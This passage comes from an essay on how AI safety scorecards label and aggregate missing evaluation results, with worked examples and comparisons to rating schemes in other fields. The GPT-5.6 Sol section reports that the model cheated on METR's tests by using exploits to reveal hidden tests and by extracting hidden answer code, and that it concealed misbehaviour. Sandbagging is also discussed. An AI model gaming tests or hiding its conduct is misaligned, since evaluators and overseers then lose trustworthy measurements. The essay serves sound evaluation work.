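M then scores 70, and it stays at 70 even if all its other scores rise to 100. A one-point change in the lowest score never moves the overall score by more than one point. The choice of 30 is still a judgement, and converting the result to colours reintroduces a threshold, since Green would need a lowest score of at least 45. A publisher using this rule should therefore publish the number as well as the colour.

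All these problems are smaller when the floor is well below the scores of most safe systems. For example, suppose a system has a true score of 78 on each of ten dimensions, with the same test errors. Under the worst-component rule, it is rated Green only if all ten measured scores are at least 75, which happens about 4% of the time. If Green instead requires an average of at least 75 and a floor of 50, the system is rated Green about 97% of the time, because test errors almost never push a score below 50.

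### No result, no pass

Suppose M's developer raises its oversight score from 40 to 55. The average of M's five tested dimensions is now 81, and all five scores are above 50. If the rule is "no dimension below 50", someone could argue that M is Green because it has no manipulation score that could be below 50. If the rule is "a score of at least 50 on every applicable dimension", M cannot be Green until somebody tests it for manipulation. The publisher should use the second wording, because a floor is meant to establish that a system reached a minimum, and M's other scores, which originally ranged from 40 to 95, are poor evidence of what its manipulation score would be.

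The same mistake can happen in software. In many programming languages, comparing a missing number with 50 returns "false", so a script that looks for scores below the floor of 50 will pass M despite its empty cell. The script will stop M if it instead requires each score to be at least 50.

A cap that depends on a result can miss many systems that lack that result, as the hospital star ratings show. A hospital can get stars without a safety score if it has at least three measures in each of three groups, including mortality. In the 2026 ratings, 844 of the 3,203 rated hospitals had fewer than three safety measures, so the cap could not apply to them. CMS's breakdown by number of groups shows that, among hospitals with enough measures in exactly four groups, 86 got five stars but only 48 had enough safety measures for the cap to apply. At least 38 hospitals therefore got five stars without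 being subject to the cap.

CMS says hospitals generally cannot choose which measures to collect, and it leaves out results based on too few cases. AI developers can often choose which tests to run, so a cap that takes effect only after a bad result would give them a reason to skip the test.

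## Recording why a result is missing

System M's scorecard has an empty cell for manipulation because nobody has tested M for it. On another scorecard, an empty cell could mean that the developer ran a test and kept the result private, that the test went wrong, or that no good test exists. These reasons call for different responses, so the publisher should record the reason for every gap before calculating an overall rating.

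### Six reasons for an empty cell

The publisher can assign one reason to each gap by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first that gives a label:

1. Can the dimension arise for this system? If not, the label is "not applicable".
2. Has anyone run a valid evaluation of it on any version of the system? If not, the label is "not tested" when a suitable test exists and "no valid test exists" when the publisher has searched and found none.
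3. Can the publisher see the result and print it? If not, the label is "tested but not disclosed".
4. Does the result cover the current version, and is it recent enough? If not, the label is "out of date".
5. Does the result settle the rating? If not, the label is "inconclusive".

If the answer to all five questions is yes, the cell gets a rating. The order of the questions determines which label applies when two could fit. A result that is both old and unclear counts as out of date, because the current version needs a test whatever the old test showed. When a system has several evaluations, the publisher should apply the questions to the latest. Otherwise a developer could publish a good result from last year and withhold a bad one from this year.

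| Label | Evidence for it | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | A feature of the system that rules the dimension out | Check again when the system changes |
| Not tested | A suitable test, and no record that anyone ran it on this system | Run the test |
| No valid test exists | A list of the tests considered and why each one fails | Develop a test, and limit risky uses until there is one |
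| Tested but not disclosed | The name and date of the test, and who ran it | Ask for the result, or have an outside evaluator repeat the test |
| Out of date | The version and date tested, and what has changed since | Retest the current version |
| Inconclusive | The result, its margin of error, and the boundary it crosses | Repair or enlarge the test and run it again |

M converses with people, so manipulation applies to it. System N has a score for manipulation, so a test exists. There is no record of anyone running that test on M, so M's label is "not tested". The next step is to run it on M.

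"Not applicable" needs the strictest evidence, because it is the only label that means no result is needed. The evidence should concern what the system can do, not what its developer expects customers to ask. For example, a delivery company's chatbot with no access to other software cannot carry out a cyberattack, but cyber misuse still applies because the chatbot might explain to a user how to carry one out.

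A test can also cover only part of a dimension. In AILuminate, the model replies only once to each prompt. Ghosh and colleagues leave to future versions the hazards that emerge over a long conversation or build up over repeated ones. A companion chatbot that talks to the same person for months could get a good grade without any evidence about the conversations that matter most. The publisher can keep the grade but should add a note such as "long conversations not tested".

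### Why a blank, a zero and "low risk" all mislead

If a result is left blank, readers cannot tell whether the dimension does not apply to the system, the developer skipped the test, or the developer kept the result secret. They will guess, and a reader who already likes the product will probably guess that the gap is harmless.

A zero entered for a missing result looks like a measurement. On the scale used for M and N, it would mean that M had the worst possible result for manipulation, and it would lower M's average from 78 to 65. M's developer would seem to need to fix a fault, when it actually needs to run a test. On a scale that counts failures, a zero would mean the best possible result. AILuminate gives its top grade, Excellent, to a system with no unsafe responses, so a missing result entered there as zero would be graded Excellent.

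"Low risk" is the worst of the three because it reports a finding when nothing has been tested. It also removes the reason to look further. A publisher may still decide to treat an untested system as dangerous, or even as safe, when it calculates the overall rating, but it should mark this as an assumption in the cell.

### An inconclusive result: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an unusually clear example in June. It tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A long horizon matters for safety because it suggests that a model could carry out large projects, including AI research, without help.

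Sol cheated on the test, which by METR's definition means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some tasks Sol packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. As a result, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

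| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each treatment has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure gives a model no credit for an ability to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and averaging them would not produce one.

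Whether a result is inconclusive depends on the rating boundary. Suppose a scorecard rates a model Red if its horizon exceeds 24 hours. Sol's estimate is below 24 hours on the standard method and above it on the other two, and the standard method's interval includes 24 hours, so the label is "inconclusive". If the boundary were 4 hours, every estimate and the lower end of both intervals would be above it, and a publisher could reasonably rate Sol Red even though the exact figure is in doubt.

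METR used other evidence to reach a conclusion about Sol. Based on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR believed that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A scorecard could list the time horizon as "inconclusive" and report this judgement and its basis next to it. If the publisher merged the two, readers would think that the reassuring judgement came from the failed measurement.

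An outside statement also has to be about the same level as the claim it is used to confirm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days later, states that Sol does not reach High in self-improvement, the level below Critical. That may well be right, but METR's statement is about Critical, so it does not independently confirm OpenAI's claim about High.

The scorecard should also record the cheating, but in a different row, because a test that fails to measure one dimension can be good evidence about another. METR lists cheating and concealing misbehaviour among Sol's undesirable tendencies, and both are relevant to whether people can oversee the model.

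Spoiled tests are fairly easy to recognize, but it is harder to tell when a clean, reassuring result is inconclusive. A model that completes a dangerous task can do it, but one that fails might have succeeded with better prompts or more attempts, or might have failed on purpose (sandbagging). For sandbagging, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) offers the options of finding a way of testing that overcomes it or using a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. METR also observed Sol reasoning about the test environment, and warns that if later models show far fewer bad tendencies, the reason may be that they have learned to evade detection.

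The publisher often will not have the margin of error it needs. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. When a developer supplies a score close to a boundary without a margin of error, "inconclusive" is the right label until someone calculates the margin.

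### When no valid test exists

In the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognized highly persuasive AI as a potential risk but left it out of its commitments because it did not think the capability was well enough understood. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, welcome the admission but argue that a lack of understanding does not justify setting persuasion aside, whereas a well-supported claim that the risk of catastrophe is below some stated percentage would. They are right, and for the same reason a scorecard should keep a row for a dimension that nobody can measure.

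OpenAI's framework makes such dimensions easy to overlook. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it is measurable and meets several other conditions. Capabilities that fall short go into "Research Categories", which include the ability to replicate without human help, to undermine safeguards, and to work autonomously over long periods. Some of them need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Listing them separately is sensible and much better than dropping them. But the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's promise to publish capability evaluations mentions only the tracked categories, so someone who reads only those evaluations could miss the research categories.

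A publisher who uses the label "no valid test exists" should have to name the tests it rejected, or the label will become a euphemism for "not tested". A test can be valid even if most models pass it. Ulurmak and Kurban report a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had become highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to tell those models apart reliably. Such a benchmark is a poor basis for ranking, but it may still identify models that fall below a minimum standard.

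The label also needs a date. Researchers may develop a test next year, and then the same empty cell means "not tested".

### Tested but not disclosed

Some results have to stay partly private. The prompts from a biological weapons test could help an attacker. METR thinks it reasonable for developers to check outside reports for sensitive technical details, and OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarize published results to protect intellectual property or safety. A developer can usually still publish the rating, with the name of the test and the date.

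A scorecard should also record the terms under which an evaluation was done. In the Sol evaluation, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. According to METR, both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

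METR deserves credit for publishing these terms, because without them outside readers could not tell whether the evaluators never examined a topic or the developer kept it out of the report. A scorecard should therefore state whether the developer could veto publication, even if it did not use the veto. If a developer claims to have run a test but will not give the test's name, date or evaluator, the publisher has no evidence that the test took place and should record it as "not tested".

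### Changed systems and old results

MLCommons treats a system with an AILuminate grade as untested once its developer adds a new system prompt (a set of standing instructions). Without this rule, a company could earn a grade with a cautious prompt and then sell the product with a permissive one.

"Out of date" is more informative than "untested" here because it shows that an earlier result exists. The old grade can go in a note with the version it belongs to, but MLCommons is right that it should not fill the cell. The same applies to a new version of the model, new tools or a replaced filter.

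A developer that updates its model every week cannot repeat every test after each update, so the publisher needs a rule for which changes require a retest. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to repeat its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after any major algorithmic breakthrough and whenever effective computing power more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that nobody knows how often is enough, and that a 1.5-fold increase in computing power might also produce a dangerous capability. Their objection is sound, but it is more a reason to avoid relying on a single trigger than a reason to have no triggers. A publisher could combine a list of changes that always require a retest with an expiry date for every result.

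The expiry date matters even for a system that never changes, because attackers improve their prompts, as they did in the PRISM Eval study. A jailbreak result from before such an improvement shows only how the system handled the older prompts. The IUCN marks Red List assessments as needing an update after ten years. For AI, a limit of some months would make more sense, with a shorter limit for jailbreak results than for privacy results.

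### How four other fields label the unknown

The Red List, ROBINS-I, GreenScreen and CVSS v4.0 are four established rating schemes with an explicit category for missing information. ROBINS-I is a tool for judging the risk of bias in medical studies that did not assign treatments at random. GreenScreen, from the nonprofit Clean Production Action, rates chemicals from Benchmark 1 (avoid) to Benchmark 4 (prefer). CVSS v4.0, from the security association FIRST, scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10.

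| Scheme | Label for the unknown | Does it stay visible in the final rating? |
|---|---|---|
| IUCN Red List | Data Deficient, Not Evaluated | Yes, as the species' category |
| ROBINS-I (2016 version) | No information | Yes, unless a known problem is serious or critical |
| GreenScreen | Benchmark U | Yes, when the gaps rule out any numbered benchmark |
| CVSS v4.0 | Not Defined | Not in the number, but the details published with it can show it |

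An AI scorecard needs to separate two situations that the IUCN separates for species. A species is Not Evaluated if nobody has assessed it against the criteria, and Data Deficient if assessors tried but had too little information to judge its risk of extinction. Assessors can use Data Deficient when the evidence is so uncertain that both Critically Endangered and Least Concern are plausible, which is close to METR's position on Sol's time horizon. Regional lists add Not Applicable, for example for a bird that strays into the region by accident. The IUCN warns against treating Not Evaluated or Data Deficient species as if they were not threatened.

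In ROBINS-I, reviewers can answer "no information" for any of seven sources of bias. The overall judgement is "no information" if they lack information on a key source and nothing clearly points to a serious or critical problem. If any source is rated critical, the study is rated critical overall, and any missing information shows only in the ratings for each source. GreenScreen similarly puts a chemical in Benchmark 1 if it has one sufficiently severe hazard, such as causing cancer, whatever else is unknown. A chemical with no such hazard and too little data gets Benchmark U, for "unspecified". A chemical whose known hazards would qualify it for Benchmark 4, but which lacks some of the required data, can get Benchmark 3DG, where DG stands for "data gap".

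These schemes sensibly allow a bad rating based on evidence of severe danger even when other information is missing, but require more than the absence of bad results for a good rating. Under this approach, M would keep its Red for human oversight, with the missing manipulation result noted beside it.

CVSS instead replaces missing information with assumptions. One of its metrics records whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw. If analysts leave it as Not Defined, the formula assumes that they are. It also assumes the worst when an organization has not specified how much it depends on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected system. This is cautious, but a flaw with no information about attacks can score the same as one under active attack. Someone who sees only "9.3" cannot tell which metrics the analysts set. The string of codes published with the score shows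 this, and a label such as CVSS-B shows that the score uses only the basic metrics.

Not Defined also has more than one meaning in CVSS. For the metrics that let an organization adjust a basic value to its own circumstances, it means the basic value is used unchanged, and for a group of supplementary metrics it has no effect on the score. An AI scorecard should avoid giving one label several meanings. It can use the worst-case assumption in its calculations, as long as the cell still shows "not tested".

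### OpenAI's row for "unknown unknowns"

The sample scorecard in OpenAI's 2023 framework did the reverse of CVSS. Below the four named risk categories, it had a row for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified, rated Low both before and after safeguards. OpenAI labelled the whole scorecard as an illustration with invented ratings. But a template shows people how to fill in the real scorecard, and this one wrongly implied that unidentified risks could be rated Low.

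In the same document, OpenAI explained that "low" generally means that a category of risk is not yet a significant problem. A developer can support that rating for hacking by giving a model hacking challenges, and OpenAI sketched example tests for each of the four named categories. It could not have any for unknown unknowns, because a test needs a known target. The Low rating after safeguards is even harder to support, because nobody can check whether a safeguard works against a danger nobody has thought of. OpenAI also called its list of categories "almost certainly not exhaustive", which is a reason to expect missing risks but does not justify rating them Low.

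The row could not have affected a decision either. Under OpenAI's rule, the highest-rated category set the overall risk, so a row that was always rated Low, the bottom of the scale, would reassure readers without changing the overall rating.

Critics disagreed about what OpenAI should have done instead. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought unknown unknowns were likely to be the most important risks. He rated GPT-4-Turbo Medium in that category, or 2.2 on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). Collman and colleagues, writing in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praised OpenAI for acknowledging the problem but criticized its plan to identify and track new risks "as they emerge", because a developer needs protection against dangers it has not identified yet.

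OpenAI dropped the row when it rewrote the framework in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the change, saying the row "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The GPT-4o scorecard supports the claim that OpenAI ignored the row, since it rated only the four named categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI would now deal with unknown risks by revising the framework once they became known. He thought the purpose of the category was to take such risks seriously before anyone could name them.

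The two sides are mostly talking about different things. Unknown unknowns never made sense as a row of test results, and thezvi's 2.2 is an informed guess that no evaluation could confirm. But unknown unknowns are as important a reason for caution as he says, and a developer can respond with wider safety margins, a slower release or closer monitoring. The new research categories do not cover unknown unknowns, because OpenAI has already identified everything in them.

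A publisher can report untested risks on a scorecard without a rating. It can give each identified risk its own row, even if the entry is "no valid test exists", and state underneath who searched for other risks, for how long, and what they found. Readers can weigh a statement such as "Twelve outside experts spent two weeks looking for new kinds of risk and found none". If the publisher also estimates the risk from everything still unidentified, it should call the result an estimate and name the people who made it.

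## Calculating an overall rating when results are missing

Even if the publisher marks the gap in System M's results with a label such as "not tested", it still has to decide how the aggregation rule handles that gap. M's five known scores are 85, 90, 95, 80 and 40, which add up to 390. If *x* is the missing manipulation score, M's equally weighted average is (390 + *x*) / 6. The publisher can treat *x* in five ways, and comparing the results with System N's average of 74.2 shows how much the choice matters.

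| Treatment of the gap | M's average | Colour | Ahead on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the dimension and rescale the weights | 78.0 | Green | M |
| Score it zero | 65.0 | Amber | N |
| Fill in N's score of 75 | 77.5 | Green | M |
| Give the lowest and highest possible averages | 65.0 to 81.7 | Amber or Green | Open |
| Withhold the average | None | None | Open |

Rescaling means dividing the weighted total by the combined weight of only the dimensions that have results. With equal weights, the publisher divides M's total of 390 by five instead of six, which gives 78. Filling the gap with M's own average gives the same rating, since (390 + 78) / 6 = 78. Rescaling therefore also estimates the missing score, even though nobody has to invent one, and that estimate is strange for a system whose known scores run from 40 to 95.

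Zero is the lowest score M could get, so 65 is the lowest M's average could be, but it is a poor estimate of the actual average.

The lowest and highest possible averages are the bounds. If the weights add up to 1, scores run from 0 to 100, and the missing dimensions have a combined weight of *u*, then

lowest = sum of weight × score over the known dimensions

highest = lowest + 100*u*

The gap between the bounds, in points, therefore equals the percentage of the weight that is missing. M is missing a sixth of the weight, so its bounds are 16.7 points apart. The bounds don't account for errors in the five scores M has. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5, the publisher should widen the bounds by nearly 4 points at each end.

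N's average of 74.2 lies within M's bounds, so either system could rank higher. The publisher can add that M's average is higher than N's only if M's manipulation score is above 55, and is Green only if that score is at least 60. I would print those two thresholds before the bounds, because a reader who knows something about M can judge whether a score above 55 is likely.

### Ratings that the gap cannot change

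Under some rules, the missing score makes no difference to the order.

| Rule | System M, for any manipulation score | System N | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 65.0 to 81.7 | 74.2 | M if its score is above 55 |
| Geometric mean | 0 to 78.4 | 74.1 | M if its score is above about 71 |
| Average, at most 30 points above the lowest score | 30 to 70 | 74.2 | N |
| Worst component | 0 to 40 | 70 | N |

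A floor can determine a colour rating in the same way. With a floor of 50 for Green, M is Amber whatever it would score on a manipulation test, because its average cannot fall below 65.

Three-valued logic shows why some missing results affect the overall rating and others don't. In ordinary logic, a statement is either true or false. The logician Stephen Kleene's version of three-valued logic adds "unknown". "A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other is unknown, and false only if both parts are false. "A and B" is false if either part is false, even if the other is unknown, and true only if both parts are true.

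A rule that fails a system for any Red result is a long "or" statement, and a rule that requires every dimension to pass is a long "and" statement.

| Results on six dimensions | "At least one failure" | "Every dimension passed" |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, four passes, one gap (System M) | True | False |
| Five passes, one gap | Unknown | Unknown |
| Six passes | False | True |

When a system must pass every test to pass overall, a single failure is enough to fail it, even if other results are missing. If the system passed all the completed tests but one result is missing, its overall rating is still undetermined, because the missing test could reveal a failure.

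The database language SQL uses the same logic, so a search for scores below 50 and a search for scores of at least 50 both leave out M's manipulation result.

An average rating can also be certain despite a missing result, but this is less reassuring. If a system has five scores of 90 and one missing score, its average must be between 75 and 91.7, so it is rated Green even if the missing score is 0. The rating is certain only because averaging lets five good results make up for a complete failure on the sixth.

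### Why the result is missing

When the overall rating depends on a missing score, the publisher needs to estimate that score, and the estimate depends on why the score is missing. Statisticians distinguish three ways that data can go missing.

Scores are *missing completely at random* if the chance that a score is missing does not depend on any score, known or unknown. For example, a server failure might delete every tenth result.

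Scores are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on things the publisher can see. Suppose evaluators with a small budget test only large models for manipulation. Large and small models may well have different scores, but among models of the same size, the gaps are unrelated to the scores. The publisher can then estimate a missing score from models of a similar size. (The name is confusing, since the gaps follow a pattern.)

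Scores are *missing not at random* if the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after allowing for everything the publisher can see. This happens when developers skip the tests they expect to fail, or run them and keep the bad results private.

The third mechanism can make estimates badly wrong. Suppose systems' true manipulation scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and developers run the test only when they correctly expect a score above 60. The published scores then average 80, while the missing ones would average 30. A publisher who fills the gaps with the published average overrates the untested systems by 50 points on average, and collecting more published scores will not reduce this error.

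The OECD handbook notes that no statistical test can detect this mechanism, because the evidence for it is in the missing values, and that most ways of filling gaps require one of the other two mechanisms. The publisher has to rely on knowing how the gap arose. When developers choose what to test, it is safest to assume that the missing scores are worse than the published ones until someone shows otherwise. Rescaling is unsafe here because it gives M a score of 78 for manipulation, and a developer who expected 78 would have had little reason to avoid the test. If the true score is 30, M's average is 70, which is rated Amber and is lower than N's.

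Rescaling can also go wrong when nobody has hidden a result. If manipulation is a hard test on which most systems score about 40, and a server failure erases M's result, rescaling still gives M a 78. For the estimate to be fair, the missing dimension must also be about as easy for M as the others.

### How SecLens rescales

Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *SecLens*, rescale in this way. They rate how well language models find security flaws in code, so their scores measure usefulness more than safety, but the arithmetic is the same. They tested 12 models on 406 tasks and calculated a separate overall score for each of five roles, such as a company's security chief or its head of engineering. Each role has its own weights. The formula is

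overall score = 100 × (sum of weight × score) / (sum of weights)

where both sums cover only the dimensions with data, and each score runs from 0 to 1.

Some gaps are harmless. In the simpler of the two test setups, the prompt contains the code and the model has no tools, so the dimensions for tool use don't apply. Because the same dimensions are missing for every model, rescaling keeps the comparison fair.

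Halder and colleagues handled the cost dimensions differently. They had cost data for eight models but not for the four they reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many developers. They dropped the cost dimensions for those four and rescaled their scores. They warn readers comparing providers that these scores reflect fewer dimensions.

Their published weights show how much it matters. The eight models with cost data scored between 78 and 99 out of 100 on one cost dimension, price per task. They all scored practically zero on the other, detection accuracy per dollar, because full marks require a value of 100 and the best model reached 0.042. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-Coder-Plus, one of the four models without cost data, in the simpler setup.

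| Role | Applicable weight with data | Published score | Bounds | Score if its costs were like the other models' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of engineering | 55 of 62 | 76.9 | 68.2 to 79.5 | 77.0 to 79.4 |
| Chief AI officer | 52 of 65 | 68.0 | 54.4 to 74.4 | 60.4 to 62.0 |

Of the cost measures, only price per task counts for the head of engineering, and rescaling probably makes Qwen3-Coder-Plus look slightly worse than it should. Accuracy per dollar also counts for the chief AI officer, and rescaling lets the model avoid the near-zero score that every model with cost data received on that measure. Its published score ranks it fourth of 12. If its costs were similar to those of the eight models with cost data, it would rank below all of them, the lowest of which scored 65.6. Nobody seems to have hidden the missing cost data, whose absence depends on which service the researchers used,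 but the omission still moves the model by several places.

Rescaling also makes it easy to lose track of what a score includes. Halder and colleagues say the head of engineering's score rewards "actionable findings" and low cost. But under their rules, actionable findings did not count for any model in this setup, and cost did not count for the Qwen models. A rescaled score should at least come with a list of the dimensions used to calculate it.

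### Rescaling only where a score has no meaning

A narrower use of rescaling appears in Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, who test whether AI agents resist attacks while carrying out tasks such as answering email. They give an agent up to three scores per task. Outcome safety measures whether harm was prevented, security awareness whether the agent recognized the risk, and task utility whether it completed the legitimate part of the job. The total is

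total = α × outcome safety + β × security awareness + γ × task utility

where the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. If a score has no meaning for a type of task, its weight is zero.

| Type of task | Tasks | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack hidden in outside content, stored memory or an add-on skill | 395 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Openly harmful request from the user | 46 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Risky but innocent request, with no attacker | 55 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

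When a user simply asks for something harmful, the agent has no legitimate task to complete, so evaluators should leave out the task utility score. A zero would penalize the agent for refusing, and full marks would give it credit for work it didn't do. The comparison between agents stays fair because the score is missing due to the task itself, and is therefore missing for every agent.

Li and colleagues set the remaining weights by hand, at 0.7 and 0.3. Rescaling the original 0.6 and 0.2 in proportion would have given 0.75 and 0.25. An agent that prevents all harm without noticing the attack therefore gets 0.70 for an openly harmful request instead of 0.75. The difference is small, but a publisher who does this should explain both why one weight was dropped and why the ratio between the other two changed.

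### Withholding the score

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, refuse to calculate an overall score until every dimension with a positive weight has a result. They rate AI models that control robots, on capability (*P*), affordability of training (*T*), affordability of deployment (*D*), research value (*V*) and reproduction evidence (*R*). Each runs from 0 to 100. Their balanced formula is

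*S* = 0.30*P* + 0.20*T* + 0.20*D* + 0.15*V* + 0.15*R*

They print a dash for a missing dimension and do not move its weight to the others. Next to the dash they print the coverage, which is

*q* = sum of weight × share of that dimension's inputs with data

One model had full data on everything except deployment affordability, which combines file size (20%), memory use (40%) and response time (40%). Only the file size was available, so its coverage was 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15, or 84%. From the published figures, its overall score must lie between about 62 and 78. This range spans 16 points because the missing results carry 16% of the weight.

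The rule prevents a mistake that rescaling would have caused. Ma and colleagues trained their own version of a model called OpenWAM and rated it alongside the version its developers released. The released version has no training score because nobody had measured the resources used to train it. Rescaling would put it ahead, 74.4 to 70.9. With the same training score as the other version, it would be behind, 68.1 to 70.9.

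Coverage is useful, but Ma and colleagues point out that it is neither a probability of success nor a measure of statistical confidence. It also depends on the weights. With the same evidence, the model with 84% coverage has 92% under weights for teams with little money for training and 72% under weights that emphasize deployment. A safety scorecard could have 95% coverage even if the one missing result is for biological weapons.

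They do use a zero for one part of the research-value score, which depends on whether local experiments have isolated the effect of a model's main mechanism. No such experiment existed for any of the four model families, so all four got zero for that part. This is correct because the dimension rates how much evidence exists, and there was none. A safety scorecard could do the same for a dimension such as "publishes its test methods", but not for manipulation.

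If a report withholds the overall rating whenever a result is missing, readers may get no overall ratings at all. All 12 models in the *RoboSeed* assessment have a dash instead of an overall score because none had the memory and response-time measurements. Under this rule, a safety scorecard with a row that nobody knows how to test would never produce an overall rating.

Withholding every rating when results are missing is also too strict for safety. M's coverage is 83%, so this rule would withhold its rating even if the known results already settled it as Red. A publisher should withhold only good ratings until the evidence is complete.

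### Filling the gap with an estimate

Imputation means replacing a missing score with an estimate. The OECD handbook groups the ways of handling missing scores into deleting incomplete cases, filling each gap with one estimate, and filling each gap with many estimates.

Deletion would remove either M from the comparison or manipulation from both systems. Removing manipulation leaves a comparison of 78 to 74 that covers only the other five dimensions.

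For single imputation, the publisher can use the average of the other systems' scores, the score of the most similar system, or a value from an outside source, such as a test of M's predecessor. With only M and N on the card, the first two both give 75. An outside source could give any value, and the predecessor's score would be a poor estimate if the developer had changed the model much since.

Regression predicts the missing score from the scores M does have, using systems with complete results to learn the relationship. The choice of predictor can change the ranking. Suppose that, in a larger group of systems, manipulation scores follow 30 + half the harmful-content refusal score about as closely as they follow 30 + half the human oversight score. The first formula gives M 77.5 for manipulation and an average of 77.9. The second gives M 50 and an average of 73.3, which puts M behind N.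 A regression with both predictors would give a score somewhere between, but M's combination of 95 and 40 may be so unusual that the other systems' results are of little use in predicting its manipulation score.

Any single estimate also looks more certain than it is, because the formula uses it like a measured score. Multiple imputation fills the gap many times with different plausible values and shows how much the result varies. If the plausible values for M's missing score are normally distributed with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15, M is ahead of N in 91% of the fills and its average is Green in 84%.

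Those percentages are only as reliable as the assumed distribution. A publisher who suspects that M's developer avoided the test should shift the distribution downward until the conclusion changes. If the centre drops by 20 points to 55, M is ahead in only half the fills. The publisher can then report that M's lead depends on its manipulation score being less than 20 points below N's, and readers can decide whether they believe that.

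In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) use rankings to compare language systems when some have no score on a whole task. For each task, they consider every complete ranking that agrees with the known results. If A beat B and nobody tested C, there are three such rankings, with C first, second or last. C beats A in one of them and B in two, so C gets a third of a win over A and two thirds of a win over B. They add up these fractions across all tasks and rank the systems by their totals, a method known as a Borda count.

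The missing manipulation result counts as half a win each for M and N. M wins the comparison by 4.5 to 1.5, and would still win by 4 to 2 if a test showed that N was better on manipulation. The missing result therefore cannot change the order, but M would stay ahead even with a manipulation score of zero. This makes the method, like other rules based on ranks, a bad fit for severe risks.

Himmi and colleagues tested their method by deleting scores from complete benchmarks and comparing the new rankings with the originals. When between 5% and 40% of the scores were missing, their method's rankings were closer to the originals than rankings made by averaging the remaining scores. Depending on the benchmark, the two methods agreed on the best system only 10% to 52% of the time. The scores were deleted at random, so the experiments support using the method when gaps are accidental, but don't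 show how it performs when developers leave out their worst results.

### Estimating everything from one underlying score

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI uses to track progress in AI, works with far more missing results than any of these. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Its dataset contains 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four in five scores were missing, even after the researchers removed models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

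The method resembles the item response theory in the HarmBench audit, but works on whole benchmarks instead of single prompts. It assumes that one number, *C*, describes each model's capability, and gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability *C* equals a benchmark's difficulty *D* scores 50% on it. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and the slope *a* that best fit the known scores. Since only differences between *C* and *D* matter, Ho and colleagues set the scale by fixing one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

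On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the older GPT-4o 1.77. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of about 88% for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-4o. It gives these predictions even if neither model has been tested on the benchmark, so it could fill any gap in the table.

For capabilities, the assumption works fairly well. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures measure how well the formula matches the scores used to fit it, which is an easier test than predicting missing scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models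 tended to do the opposite.

A single number is much more doubtful for safety than for capability. Capability scores tend to rise together because a generally better model does better at most tasks. Safety scores depend more on separate decisions by the developer, such as which requests to train a model to refuse and how to train it to accept correction. The HarmBench audit found more than one underlying trait in refusals of harmful requests alone, and M's scores of 95 for refusal and 40 for oversight would be very hard to explain with one number. A formula based on a single number would probably give M a good manipulation score because four of its five known scores are high.

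Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. The curve is also flat near the maximum score, so results from safety tests that nearly every model passes are a poor basis for predicting scores on a different test.

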